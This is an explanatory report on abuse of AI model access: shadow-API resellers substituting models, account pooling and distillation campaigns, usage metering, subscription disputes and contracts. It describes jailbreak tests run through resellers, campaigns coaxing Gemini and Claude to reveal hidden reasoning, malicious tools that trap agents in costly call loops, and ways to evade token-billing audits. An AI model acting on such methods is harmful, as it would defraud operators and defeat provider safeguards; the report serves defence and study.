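Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of shadow APIs with official ones in March 2026, and have since revised it. They started with papers accepted in 2024 at two AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that called the same services, repeating the search until they found no new ones.

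The search found 17 services and 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing. The search could find only services used by researchers who publish their code, so it doesn't measure the whole market.

The team tested eight models on each of three popular services between September and December 2025, making 24 endpoints (one named model on one service). They sent the same questions to each endpoint and to the official interface. The models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, are now well behind the best, but the results still show what can happen when a buyer can't see where requests go.

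To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers used a fingerprinting tool. It sends a fixed set of questions, converts the replies into a list of numbers, and picks the known model whose list is the smallest distance away. By this test, 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

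In tests on the researchers' own servers, the tool wrongly flagged honest servers 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. If all 24 endpoints had been honest, it would have flagged about 24 × 0.03 = 0.7 of them, so false positives at that rate can't explain 11 failures. A second method, which tests whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, found differences in 40 of 66 comparisons.

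Not all 11 failures look like fraud. In six, the match was a cheaper or weaker model. One service advertised GPT-4o-mini, for example, but its replies resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In two others, the match was a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a cheating reseller has no obvious reason to supply. The remaining three matched a different version of the advertised model.

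### What the test scores add

The largest drop in accuracy was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through Google's own interface, but about 37 per cent on average through the three shadow APIs. On a set of legal questions, its accuracy fell by 40 to 43 percentage points.

All three services had passed the fingerprint test for this model, so the test did not detect the worst loss. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services may have served the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money. That explanation seems incomplete, because models without a separate reasoning step have long scored well above 37 per cent on such exams. The services' answers agreed with the official ones at almost the same rate, between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent, which points to a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier, a fault in shared software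 or a difference in how these services handled the test's settings.

On mathematics and science questions, the three services averaged 2.64, 6.46 and 9.81 points below the official interface. A higher price didn't predict better accuracy, but the sample of 24 endpoints is too small to rule out a link.

The researchers also sent harmful requests using known jailbreak methods and had another model score the answers for harmfulness, from 0 (harmless) to 1. Scores on the services were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than through the official interface. Under one method, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 on one service and 0.02 through the official interface. Gemini-2.5-flash scored lower on all three services than through the official interface, in one case about 0.67 compared with 0.90.

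The increases are small in absolute terms, and the decreases don't show that the services were safer. The same services gave much worse medical answers with Gemini, and a model that answers poorly will also be less useful for harmful tasks. Either way, a researcher who tests a model's safety through such a service may publish a result that doesn't apply to the official model.

### What a fingerprint cannot prove

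Fingerprint matches are probabilistic, and the tool can only match replies to models in its reference list. For the GPT-5 sold by two of the services, the closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But on a hard mathematics competition, the two services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, far better than would be expected from a model that small. A stronger model that wasn't on the list may have produced the replies.

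The tool also can't show whether the reseller intended the substitution, because the reseller's own supplier may have made it. It can't reliably detect a close copy of the advertised model or show which model the service will use tomorrow. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend official access wherever it is available. Because of these limits, they advise researchers who must use such a service to repeat the checks throughout a study, combine them with accuracy tests and publish the address they used.

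### What resale does to safety

If the tutoring company moves to a shadow API to save money, a student's question goes to the reseller along with the tutor's system prompt, and the reseller can read and keep both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that operators of resale services often save exchanges without their users' knowledge and sell them to AI developers.

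The reseller then sends the question through one of its accounts. If the request reaches the advertised provider, the provider's refusals and filters still apply, as they do with a stolen key, but the provider sees the reseller's account and nothing about the student. The account's history is also much less informative because it mixes requests from unrelated users.

Anthropic found one such account while looking into potentially dangerous biology. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used it to write a grant application, in about an hour, for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters didn't block the application, because the research had legitimate uses and focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic would have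 needed to know who the customer was to judge whether they were legitimate.

If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can ban the account, but the reseller moves the traffic to another account and the customer may not notice.

Finally, the reseller returns a reply to the tutoring company, which may have come from a different model than the one advertised. If an open-weight model wrote the reply, the advertised provider's filters did not check it. Any safety tests that the company ran on the official model would then be a poor guide to what its students see.

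### Account pooling and trial abuse

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes hacking groups linked to China that pooled accounts for their own use rather than for resale. One group tried a public program that automatically opened premium accounts and cancelled them at once. Another used software that combined several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that its members could share costs and spread their requests. Google concluded that such groups get around usage limits, pay for their operations partly by abusing trials, and protect themselves against bans.

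The numbers of buyers and sellers of ready-made accounts both rose sharply in 2026 on the underground forums that Google monitors, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher. Most of the demand was for commercial models such as Claude and Gemini, and for AI programming tools.

If each account is limited to 200 requests a day, a pool of 1,000 accounts can send 200,000, and each new account can come with another free trial.

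### Copying a model through many accounts

The largest known pools have been used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. In its largest case so far, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

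The table gives the average traffic per account in four of the campaigns. The counts and attributions come from Anthropic.

| Developer | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | 13 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the peak day | More than 3,500 | 860 |

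An ordinary user might send six requests a day, so no sensible limit per account would have stopped Moonshot's traffic. Alibaba's accounts were much busier, but a program that uses a model for coding can easily make hundreds of requests a day.

Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded requests from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some of those customers had submitted sensitive material, including internal code and working credentials from major Chinese companies. Anthropic also says MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect users' exchanges with American models.

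Anthropic hasn't published all the evidence behind these attributions, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. It also supports American export controls on China, which it says distillation undermines. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond when CNBC asked them about the accusations, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

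The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a similar problem that is not limited to China, with companies and researchers around the world trying to copy Google's Gemini models. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini disclose its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

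How much the copying helps is disputed. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls the issue complex and focuses on how large the benefit is. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also warns that a model trained on Claude's answers doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. That is a good reason for concern about safety, but the size of a campaign doesn't show how much of the resulting model's ability came from Claude.

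The law is also unsettled. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a provider's terms. It considers using false identities and evading access limits the more serious legal question.

### Checking who is behind an account

Providers can make pools less profitable by making accounts harder to open. A reseller's profit on an account is roughly

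profit = s × V − k

where V is the official value of the usage before the account runs out or the provider closes it, s is the share of the official price that customers pay, and k is the cost of obtaining the account. With a $100 credit and a price of 10 per cent, the reseller loses money once k exceeds $10. An identity check raises k, and a smaller free credit or a faster ban lowers V. Stolen keys change the sum, because V can then be very large.

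Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. It has also tightened verification for its student, security research and start-up programmes because fraudsters exploited them most often. Checking every user would catch more abuse, but checking only suspicious accounts spares millions of ordinary users from handing over identity documents. A provider can reduce the privacy risk further by having a specialist company inspect the documents and keeping only the result.

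Rules about ownership and region cover customers whom identity checks alone would miss. An employee of a foreign subsidiary may have a genuine passport and a local address, so Anthropic also considers who owns the company. A provider can apply this rule only if it can find the owner, and a shell company like the one MiniMax allegedly used can hide the owner. Location is also weak evidence, since most of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

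Payment checks can block stolen cards and reveal links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times.

### Linking related accounts

A provider that can link accounts to one another can act against a whole pool. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually. Google recommends analysing network data associated with services that combine accounts.

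How much a shared signal proves depends on how often unrelated accounts share it. For any two accounts,

new odds = old odds × P(signal | same operator) / P(signal | different operators)

A provider shouldn't ban people just for sharing a network, because that can be weak evidence that their accounts have the same operator. As an invented example, suppose the odds that two new accounts have the same operator are 1 to 10,000. If half of all same-operator pairs share a payment card but only one unrelated pair in 100,000 does, a shared card multiplies the odds by 50,000, to 5 to 1. If half of all same-operator pairs share a network but one unrelated pair in 100 does too, a shared network alone multiplies the odds by only 50, to 1 to 200.

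Multiplying signals together is valid only if they are independent, and they often aren't. When a school adopts the algebra tutor, 300 accounts might appear in one morning, on one network and one payment card. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that sudden bursts of new accounts are a warning sign, according to Adevărul. The school's burst would be harmless. Verifying the organisation solves this, because the school can confirm that the accounts belong to it.

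Linking accounts also reduces customers' privacy. To find pools that span several companies, Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. This can expose networks that no single company would see, but other companies may also repeat one company's mistake. A customer who loses access to several services at once needs a way to appeal to a person.

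### Restricting accounts by degrees

A provider that isn't certain an account is abusive can slow it, lower its limit or ask for identification before banning it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic uses bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries against persistent abusers. Charging makes repeated attempts expensive, but a customer wrongly classed as an abuser would pay for answers it never received.

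Other measures reduce the value of what a pool collects. Anthropic gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. With Claude Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because attackers did this to make the model reveal its reasoning. The restriction also affects some honest developers who edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. Google says its real-time defences can make a copied model perform worse.

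On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts and put its system's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The reported reduction covers only extraction that Anthropic recognises, and distillers who adapt may be harder to detect. Even an error rate this low can affect many honest users at this scale, as with the detectors of prompt extraction.

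Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue to enforce these measures. Klein told CNBC that stopping the abuse completely is very hard but that slowing it is worthwhile. That standard is sensible because enforcement can make a pool too expensive for most buyers without eliminating it.

### Researchers shut out by geography

Regional rules exclude people based on where they live, regardless of how they plan to use a model. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers in the shadow-API study worked at institutions in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't treat these researchers' use of the services as misconduct. Many of the researchers faced tight budgets and pressure to publish, and no norm at the time required them to verify which model they were using.

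In May 2026 Anthropic banned researchers in an unsupported region who had used Claude to study venoms and toxins as part of state-supported programmes. One project aimed to develop painkillers, but its data could also have helped someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic's biological filter had let most of the work through by design, because it can't reliably distinguish drug developers from weapons developers. Anthropic ended the researchers' access under its regional rule instead. However, when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

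A regional ban therefore stops some risky work along with much more that is harmless, and it pushes some harmless users towards resellers, where the provider knows even less about them. Verified access for individual institutions would better separate risky work from harmless work, though sanctions, export controls and national security policy may rule it out in some countries. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest academic pricing, sponsored access and collaborations in which co-authors in supported regions run the official queries. Where a study doesn't need the strongest model, researchers can run an open-weight model on their own machines and know exactly which model answered.

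## How usage is metered, and how meters are protected

If a platform's meter is badly designed, a user can get more than they paid for even without pooling accounts. The meter has to calculate each request's cost and check that the account has enough funds to cover it before the money is spent.

### What a request costs

Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads afresh, the tokens it reads from a cache and the tokens it writes:

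cost = fresh input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price

Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a lower price. The algebra tutor's system prompt is a good candidate for caching because it opens every request.

Suppose fresh input costs $5 per million tokens, cached input $0.50 and output $25. A student's question arrives with a cached system prompt of 3,000 tokens and 500 tokens of new text, and the model writes an 800-token reply. The request costs $0.0015 + $0.0025 + $0.02, or 2.4 cents, and the reply accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

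Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for that text at the output price, although most providers show them only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens. At the prices above, that much reasoning would raise the cost of the student's question to about 9 cents.

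A plan that allows twenty questions a day would therefore cost the platform about 48 cents per student if the questions were simple, and $1.79 if they all needed that much reasoning. The platform can still advertise a number of questions, since students understand that better than tokens, but it should meter usage in money.

### Limiting speed with a token bucket

One common design for a rate limit is the token bucket. Despite the name, the bucket holds permits, which may stand for requests or for text tokens. Permits refill at a fixed rate r up to a ceiling B, so the number available at any moment is

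available = min(B, previous level + r × seconds elapsed)

The server accepts a request if the bucket holds enough permits, then removes the permits the request uses. If the tutor's bucket holds up to ten permits and gains one every 30 seconds, a student can ask ten questions at once and then two a minute. In any t seconds, an account can use at most B + r × t permits, where B is the bucket's capacity and r is the number of permits added per second. For the tutor, that is 130 questions in an hour.

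A counter that resets at midnight is simpler, but a student limited to twenty questions a day can ask twenty at 23:59 and twenty more a minute later. A bucket that holds twenty questions and refills over a day also allows nearly forty in the first 24 hours, but not within two minutes.

Some services limit usage over both a short period and a long one. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes a five-hour limit and a weekly limit on its subscriptions, of which the promotion raised only the weekly one, by half. A week contains more than 33 five-hour periods, so the weekly limit mostly affects people who keep a program running day and night. In October 2026 Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but left the weekly limit unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*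 (2026). Newer accounts could still face the five-hour limit, which suggests that Anthropic uses it partly to restrict accounts it doesn't yet trust.

### Reserving money before the call

A rate limit doesn't stop a user from spending more than their balance. Suppose a user has $1.00 left and sends 20 requests at once, each costing $0.20. A simple meter checks the balance, forwards the request and charges the account when the reply comes back. If all 20 checks happen before the first charge, the balance is still $1.00 each time, so the meter forwards every request. The provider bills the platform $4.00, and the platform loses $3.00.

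A sound meter reserves the money first:

1. It calculates the most the request could cost, using the length of the input and the maximum length it will allow for the reply.
2. It compares that amount with the balance and subtracts it in one indivisible operation, so that no other request can read the balance in between. If the balance is too low, it refuses the request.
3. It forwards the request with the same maximum length attached.
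4. When the provider reports the actual usage, it refunds the difference.

In the example, the first five requests reserve the whole dollar and the meter refuses the other 15. If each of the five turns out to cost only $0.08, the meter returns $0.60 and the user can send three more.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested what happens when several AI agents draw on one budget at the same time. The unprotected version overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the shared balance properly, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. It counts in the study's favour that Khan, who wrote a software library to prevent the fault, reports that the locked counter worked just as well. The library's advantage is that a programmer who forgets the lock gets an error before the software runs.

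Khan also compared designs that limit a single agent. Limits on the number of steps were poor substitutes for a limit on spending. The worst overshot its budget by as much as 1,395 per cent, though that budget was about half a cent, which a single wordy reply could exceed. Two designs, including the budget feature in the LiteLLM gateway, tracked spending but checked it after each call, so they let one call too many through. The loss is small when one user sends one request at a time, but 20 simultaneous requests produce the $3.00 fault again.

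Reservation limits how many requests honest users can run at once, because the maximum is usually far above the true cost. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what the calls actually cost. At five times, a request that will cost $0.04 ties up $0.20, so a user with $1.00 can run only five requests at once, though they could pay for 25. A method that learned from earlier calls cut the typical reservation to about twice the true cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought it close to the true cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, a delay a student would notice.

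Khan warns that providers of reasoning models may bill for hidden reasoning that the maximum reply length doesn't cover, in which case the reservation is no longer an upper bound. The platform then also has to set the provider's own limit on reasoning and treat its reservation as a backup.

### Design faults and their repairs

A meter can do this arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong total if its inputs are wrong. The worst mistake is to let the user's device report the usage. A student can change what the phone sends, so the server should take its figures from the provider's usage report and use the app only to display them. The server should also look up the student's plan and permitted model itself, since otherwise a student could request an expensive model and be charged for a cheap one.

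Some meters limit usage per session instead of per account, so a student gets a new allowance each time they log out and back in or open the app on a second device. The counter should belong to the account and sit in a store that all the platform's servers share. Without a shared store, a platform with four servers can give each user up to four allowances. Khan notes that protections inside one program don't extend to others, and recommends a distributed quota service for platforms with many users.

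An agent may answer one question by running several web searches, a paid database lookup and three sub-agents, each of which calls a model many times. A meter that counts the question as one request misses most of the cost. The platform should give the original question an identifier and charge every resulting call to it, including the software's own background calls. Each sub-agent should receive a fixed budget, deducted from its parent's before the sub-agent starts. With a budget of $0.20, for example, the main agent could give three sub-agents $0.05 each and keep $0.05 to write the answer.

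Background calls can be expensive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, summarises long conversations to shorten them, and a fault once made it do so in a loop. One user spent $235 in four days. Khan records that a fix followed two days after the report. That user paid for the calls, but on a flat-rate platform the operator would have paid.

If a student closes the app halfway through a reply, the provider still bills for the tokens it has generated, but Khan notes that a cancelled reply may arrive without the final usage report. If the meter records zero when the report is missing, cancelled requests are free. It is safer to keep the reservation until the actual figure arrives. Khan's library goes further and keeps the whole reservation when a call fails, which protects the budget but would be harsh on a student who lost their connection. A platform could instead charge for the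 input and the text already delivered, then correct the amount when it compares its records with the provider's.

Retries cause the opposite error, charging the customer twice for one answer. The usual fix is for the app to attach a unique identifier to each request. If the same identifier comes back, the server returns the stored answer and charges nothing more. The server has to tie the identifier to the account and the exact text of the request, or somebody could reuse a paid identifier with new questions. The platform should also cap its own automatic retries, which cost it money even if the customer pays only once. Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's catalogue of budget failures, with 27 of 110 entries.

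A free trial can be abused even when the meter is accurate, because each new account gets a new allowance. At about 9 cents a question, a trial of twenty questions costs the platform up to $1.79, and a thousand false accounts cost about $1,790. Besides checking identities and linking accounts, the platform can cap total daily spending on trials. One abuser could still use up the cap early in the day and leave nothing for anyone else, so the platform should reserve part of it for verified users, such as pupils of a school that has signed up. It can also run trials on a cheaper model.

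Support chatbots often have no meter because companies want customers to use them freely and without logging in. Anyone who uses a shop's chatbot as a free general assistant is therefore spending the shop's money. A rule in the system prompt to discuss only orders and returns isn't enough by itself, so the shop also needs limits outside the model. It can use a small model, refuse very long messages and cap replies at, say, 300 tokens. That is enough to explain a returns policy but of little use to someone who wants a program written, and at $25 per million tokens each reply costs less than a cent. A daily limit on the whole chatbot's usage contains the remaining misuse, provided customers can still reach a person once the limit runs out.

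### Flat-rate subscriptions in unapproved tools

A flat monthly price works only if most subscribers use much less than the maximum. Suppose 100 people each pay $100 a month and use computing that costs the provider $60. The provider takes in $10,000 and spends $6,000. If ten of them then each connect a program that runs all day and uses $1,000 of computing a month, the provider's costs rise to $15,400. This can happen without any of the ten exceeding a limit, because the provider set the limits assuming few people would reach them.

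In 2026 that program was often OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email, research and programming for its user. It needs a model, and some users supplied one by signing in with a consumer subscription instead of paying by the token for the provider's API. They signed in through OAuth, a standard method that lets a person log in once and gives an app a credential to act for them. The providers had issued those credentials for their own apps.

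Google was the first to act against OpenClaw users on a large scale. In February it restricted people who had connected the agent to Antigravity, its programming platform. According to VentureBeat, Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind said that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service, that capacity was limited and that the company wanted to be fair to its "actual users". He also acknowledged that some of those affected hadn't known they were breaking the terms.

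Developers objected mainly that people paying $250 a month had lost access without warning. Some said they had lost their whole Google account, although Google said it had cut off only Antigravity. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the move "draconian" and said that Anthropic, by contrast, had contacted him about problems, according to Business Today (2026). Steinberger was not neutral, as OpenAI had announced a week earlier that he was joining the company.

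Google restored the restricted accounts on 27 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and promised clear steps for recovering accounts in future. It still prohibited using third-party tools with an Antigravity login, naming OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code, and told people who wanted such tools to use an API key. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked whether the ban had ended and received a copy of the clause against using third-party software to access the service.

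The dispute resumed in late November with more bans. Google rewrote the Antigravity terms on 1 December, and Copes (2026) explains in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* that violations no longer affect the user's Google account. This is an improvement, because losing an email account and years of photographs is a disproportionate penalty for using the wrong programming tool.

Anthropic throttled Claude Code in 2025 after finding that some people ran it around the clock. Early in 2026 it introduced checks that identify the program making a request, which shut out third-party tools posing as Claude Code. From 4 April, subscribers could no longer run OpenClaw within their monthly plan and had to buy extra usage or use an API key. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic removes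 OpenClaw from Claude plans, adds extra charges for use*, 2026). Affected subscribers received a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. Steinberger and a colleague tried to dissuade Anthropic but failed, according to heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*.

In May Anthropic announced a broader change, to start on 15 June. Chat and ordinary use of Claude Code would keep their existing limits. Automated use, including third-party apps built on Anthropic's Agent SDK (its toolkit for building agents), would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reported that the credit would be charged at full API prices. A subscriber on the $200 plan who had been getting $1,000 worth of automated use would have had to pay another $800 to keep the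 same level of use. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users that work they did through the editor would no longer count towards their plan's existing limits.

Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start, and it never took effect. The company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed that the toolkit and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its larger plans without taking anything away.

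The rules remain confusing, however. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a developer's blog post from July, reproduces a warning from an independent programming tool that Claude subscribers would pay per token to use it. That seems to contradict Anthropic's page from three weeks before. Both are probably right, with usage counting towards the plan in tools built on Anthropic's toolkit but not in tools that reuse the login in their own way. Subscribers can't reasonably be expected to know which kind they have installed.

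The post's main complaint is lock-in. The developer prefers a rival interface but can't use the subscription there, and argues that Anthropic has little reason to fix Claude Code's faults when its users are captive. VentureBeat similarly suggested that providers want to keep the subscription revenue and usage data for themselves.

Both explanations have some merit. The capacity problem is real, and both companies still let any tool use the API at API prices. But a provider worried only about cost could cap subscribers' tokens and let them use any software. Restricting the software takes the discount away from light users of rival tools as well as heavy ones. The companies' best reply is that their own apps are easier to predict and can be made to reuse cached text, so the same allowance costs them less to provide, but neither company offered figures to support this.

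The rules for platforms are clearer. Anthropic requires developers who build products on Claude to use API keys, and doesn't let them offer a Claude login in their own apps or send their users' requests through subscription credentials. The tutoring company therefore can't run its app on somebody's $200 plan, even if it has only a few students. A platform may, however, host an unmodified copy of Claude Code that each user signs in to.

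### Unbounded consumption and attacks on the bill

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* treats a missing or broken meter as a security risk. The entry covers any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control, which can make the service unavailable, cause financial loss or allow the model to be copied. The risk rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 list. Invicti, a security vendor, says the new entry concentrates on reasoning models and on requests that can cost the sender almost nothing but the operator a good deal. According to a security executive quoted in OWASP's announcement, the 2026 edition is also the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data.

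Some attackers send requests only to run up the account's bill, which researchers call denial of wallet. A meter that reserves money before each request runs limits the loss but, like any hard cap, can still lock out the account's owner once the budget is used up.

The attacker needn't be a user of the platform at all. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied malicious tools, such as an online lookup service that an agent consults during ordinary work. The tool returns a plausible answer padded with useless text and suggests another lookup. Most agents send the whole history back to the model at every step, so the operator pays for the padding again and again. If the first prompt has P tokens and each of N steps adds T tokens, the total input is

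N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

If the first prompt is 2,000 tokens and the prompt grows by 1,000 tokens at each step, a 20-step task uses 230,000 input tokens and a 40-step task uses 860,000, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the input bill.

Across 243 test runs on six families of models, the researchers measured total input of up to 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. The most expensive session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a normal session. A platform would barely notice one such session, but if its agent consulted the tool in a thousand sessions a day, the cost could reach $3,400 daily.

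Simple defences damage the agent's work. Deleting earlier results from the history left the agents able to finish only two of 12 tasks that depended on them. Compressing the results by fixed rules let them finish ten of the 12 on one provider's models and 11 on another's. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 per cent. The researchers then added four checks that run before any tool result returns to the model. These cover the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of chained calls and the total spent. In replays of recorded sessions, the checks contained every recurring attack, but real attackers, unlike recorded ones, could adapt to them.

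The design of the spending check also matters. In one test, an agent completed 13 of 24 honest tasks under a fixed cap of 10 cents, and 22 when the software released more money only as the task made progress. The test used a single small model, but tying spending to progress seems right for agents, because their honest tasks vary too much in length for one cap to suit them all.

Few tool makers seem to have such protection. The researchers scanned 3,830 public code repositories for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, and found visible safeguards in 71 of them, or under 2 per cent. But the study argues that the software running the agent should provide the protection, not the tool, so the scan is weak evidence of how well agents protect themselves.

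A related attack is harder to notice because the agent still completes its task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes tools that lead an agent through a long series of unnecessary calls and then return the correct result. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite the paper's highest figure as 658 times the normal number of output tokens. Checking the answer won't reveal the attack, so the platform has to compare the cost of each task with what similar tasks usually cost.

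Accidents produce the same bills. Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026, most caused by ordinary software faults. Khan found no case in which a safeguard stopped the overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly due to the method, since nobody files a complaint about an overrun that a meter prevented. For the same reason, the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

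### Whether the customer can check the bill

The meter also has to be fair to customers, who can check only part of the provider's count. If the provider publishes its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, they can count the tokens in what they sent and in the reply they see. They can't count reasoning that the provider keeps hidden, and *CoIn* (2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so customers may have to trust the provider for most of the bill.

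*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) identifies two ways to overcharge. In token inflation, a provider reports more reasoning than took place, or adds worthless reasoning so that the higher count is accurate. In call inflation, an agent service does the same with the model or tool calls it makes behind the scenes. The paper argues for audits that test whether a reported count is reasonable for the question and answer, without seeing the hidden text.

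Researchers have proposed several ways to check charges for hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens* estimates how long the reasoning should have been and compares the estimate with the bill. CoIn lets a customer verify the reported token count and gives a score that exposes filler, without revealing the reasoning.

*Token Inflation* (2026) examined three kinds of such audits and found a way around each, because the provider supplies the evidence for its own bill. A dishonest provider could evade CoIn by reusing or inventing plausible reasoning, inflating the count by an average of 1,469 per cent without detection. At that rate, a customer would pay for about 15,700 tokens when the model had written 1,000. Under another audit, based on statistics gathered over many requests, a provider could mix overstated counts with understated ones to achieve a net inflation of about 51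 per cent, even when the customer could read all the reasoning.

These figures describe what a dishonest provider could do in an experiment, and they aren't evidence that any large provider pads its bills. A large provider that did so would also have a good deal to lose, since its own staff and a court could examine records that customers never see.

Resellers have less to lose than providers if they inflate token counts. The operator of a shadow API can multiply the count, and customers can't check it against the provider's because the provider account isn't theirs. If the reseller has substituted another model, even an accurate count can differ from what the advertised model would have used, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and reason at different lengths. Customers who use a router with their own provider key can compare the router's figures with the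 provider's record of the same requests.

A platform that sells access in "credits" can be just as opaque without meaning to be. Its customers also pay for the model to read a system prompt they can't see. The tutoring company could give schools an itemised record of each request, showing the model, the number of fresh, cached, output and reasoning tokens, and the price of each. This would reveal the length of the system prompt but not its text. The company should also compare its own totals with the provider's invoice every day. A mismatch may mean that someone is evading the meter, that a cancelled request went uncounted or that students are paying for retries. The comparison won't reveal inflated reasoning, because both totals come from the provider's count. To limit inflated reasoning, the company can cap the reasoning allowed on each request. To detect it, the company can send the same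 test questions every week and watch for a rise in billed tokens.

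## What the contracts forbid and who bears the cost

When a student evades the tutor's meter or a thief uses its key, the provider still bills the tutoring company. Whether the company has to pay, and what it can do about the person responsible, depends on the contracts.

### Who has agreed to what

The tutoring company has a contract with the provider, and students or their parents have one with the tutoring company, but students normally have none with the provider. OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for businesses, therefore makes the customer responsible for its users. The customer agrees to follow a list of rules and "will not permit End Users to" break them. An end user is anyone who uses the customer's application. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, also make customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's technical documentation, which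 few users of a homework app will have heard of.

Lawyers call it flow-down when a provider requires a platform to impose the provider's rules on people who have never dealt with the provider. A platform that leaves such a rule out of its own terms is still responsible to the provider when a user breaks it, but may have no claim against that user.

Some of these duties are easy to miss. OpenAI bars customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's or guardian's consent, so the tutoring company needs that consent for its fourteen-year-olds. OpenAI also bars use outside the countries it supports, so a student who opens the app on holiday in an unsupported country could put the company in breach unless the company blocks requests from there.

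Anthropic addresses users more directly, through a *Usage Policy* that applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its services, including users of other companies' products that contain Claude. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers and their users to comply with the policy. But in most legal systems a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so if a student breaks the policy, Anthropic's contractual claim is against the tutoring company.

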